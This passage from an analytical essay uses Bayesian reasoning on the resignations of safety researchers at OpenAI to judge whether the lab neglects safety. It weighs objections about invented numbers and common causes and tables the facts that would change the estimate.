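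The two were also partly discussing different hypotheses. If a safety team has no influence, its departure reveals neglect but barely changes what the company will do, so an outsider can raise the probability of neglect without changing p(doom). A third commenter thought that OpenAI contained competing factions, that the safety faction had really wanted Superalignment, and that it was losing power. On that view, the exits do change the future, because fewer people are left to argue for caution.

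### Do invented numbers give false precision?

Nobody has measured how often safety researchers leave careful labs, so every ratio above is a guess, and multiplying guesses compounds their errors. The product would fall to 2.8 if all five ratios greater than 1 were too high by a factor of 1.5, and rise to 160 if all five were too low by that factor. Even with the prior and the discount fixed, the probability after the discount would range from 29% to 76%.

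This objection is right that 53% is too precise. An outsider should report something like "about even, perhaps anywhere from 30% to 75%", and should not rank two labs whose results differ by ten points. But an outsider who avoids numbers is still guessing. Someone who says that seven safety researchers can't all be wrong has assumed that the seven judged separately and that few of them would have left a careful lab. Writing the figures down lets another person object to the one they find implausible and see how much it affects the result.

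An outsider can also use rough numbers to rule out some conclusions. To raise a probability from 20% to 99%, the exits need a combined ratio of almost 400. If the discount halves the logarithm, the groups' ratios must multiply to more than 150,000 before the discount. Seven independent exits with a ratio of 5 each would reach only about 78,000. An outsider who was 99% sure in May 2024 must have started with a much higher prior, seen other evidence, or thought that the crisis explained very little.

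### Can a lab explain away any number of exits?

The second objection is that people can always find a common cause. A large company has a reorganisation, a share sale or a quarrel among its leaders every few months, and its defenders can attribute the next wave of resignations to whichever happened last. Labs could encourage this by announcing separate departures on the same day, as OpenAI did with three executives in September 2024.

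Choosing the discount after seeing who left is dangerous, but less so if people choose it beforehand and keep to it. If the discount halves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, each further exit from an unconnected part of the company, with a ratio of 3, still multiplies the odds by about 1.7. One such exit would raise the 53% to 67%, and four would raise it to 91%. Further exits from the same circle of friends would add much less, as they should under the discount.

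The proposed cause must also explain who left and when. If the crisis of 2023 drove people out, employees who had been on the losing side should have left at similar rates whether or not they worked on safety. People hired after the crisis should have left at the normal rate, and departures should have slowed as the crisis receded. Blaming a crisis doesn't explain exits three years later by people who joined after it.

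Some common causes are themselves evidence against the lab. If 20 people resign because managers broke a promise about safety testing, their exits count as one observation, but that observation might deserve a ratio far higher than 3. The discount for a common cause also doesn't apply to the effect of losing the staff. If a lab's safety staff all leave over an office move, nobody there is doing safety work, and the lab fits the definition of neglect until it replaces them.

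A lab's defenders must also discount evidence that favors the lab, such as the 23 decisions to stay or the hundreds of signatures on the letter supporting Altman.

### Facts that should change the discount

Most of these facts would be easy for a lab or its former employees to establish, and several need only a date.

| Fact | Change to the calculation |
| --- | --- |
| A leaver's memo, complaint or job application from before the crisis shows concern about safety | Keep more of the evidence from that exit |
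| Safety staff hired after the crisis left as fast as those who went through it | Keep more of the evidence from the whole wave |
| Staff outside the safety teams who had refused to sign the letter supporting Altman left just as fast | Keep less of the evidence from the whole wave |
| Leike had decided to go before he knew that Sutskever would | Raise Leike's ratio from 1.5 to 3, which gives 62% |
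| Leike and Sutskever had agreed to leave together | Lower Leike's ratio to 1, which gives 48% |
| Several leavers had accepted places at the same new employer before any of them resigned | Count them as one joint move |

Other facts would change a ratio rather than the discount. OpenAI's records could show how much computing power Superalignment asked for and received. The pledge is hard to judge because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that this might be quite a small amount by 2027. If the team had received its share on schedule, Leike's complaint would be much weaker evidence of neglect.

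For October 2026, it would be most useful to know what the three researchers shared. If an independent inquiry found that they had given METR only what it needed for its investigation, the ratio for the dismissals might rise from 1.5 to 4, and the probability from 44% to 62%. If it found that they had passed on trade secrets for no good reason, the ratio would fall to about 1 and the probability to 36%. ABC News reported that their letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, without having to infer anything from who left.
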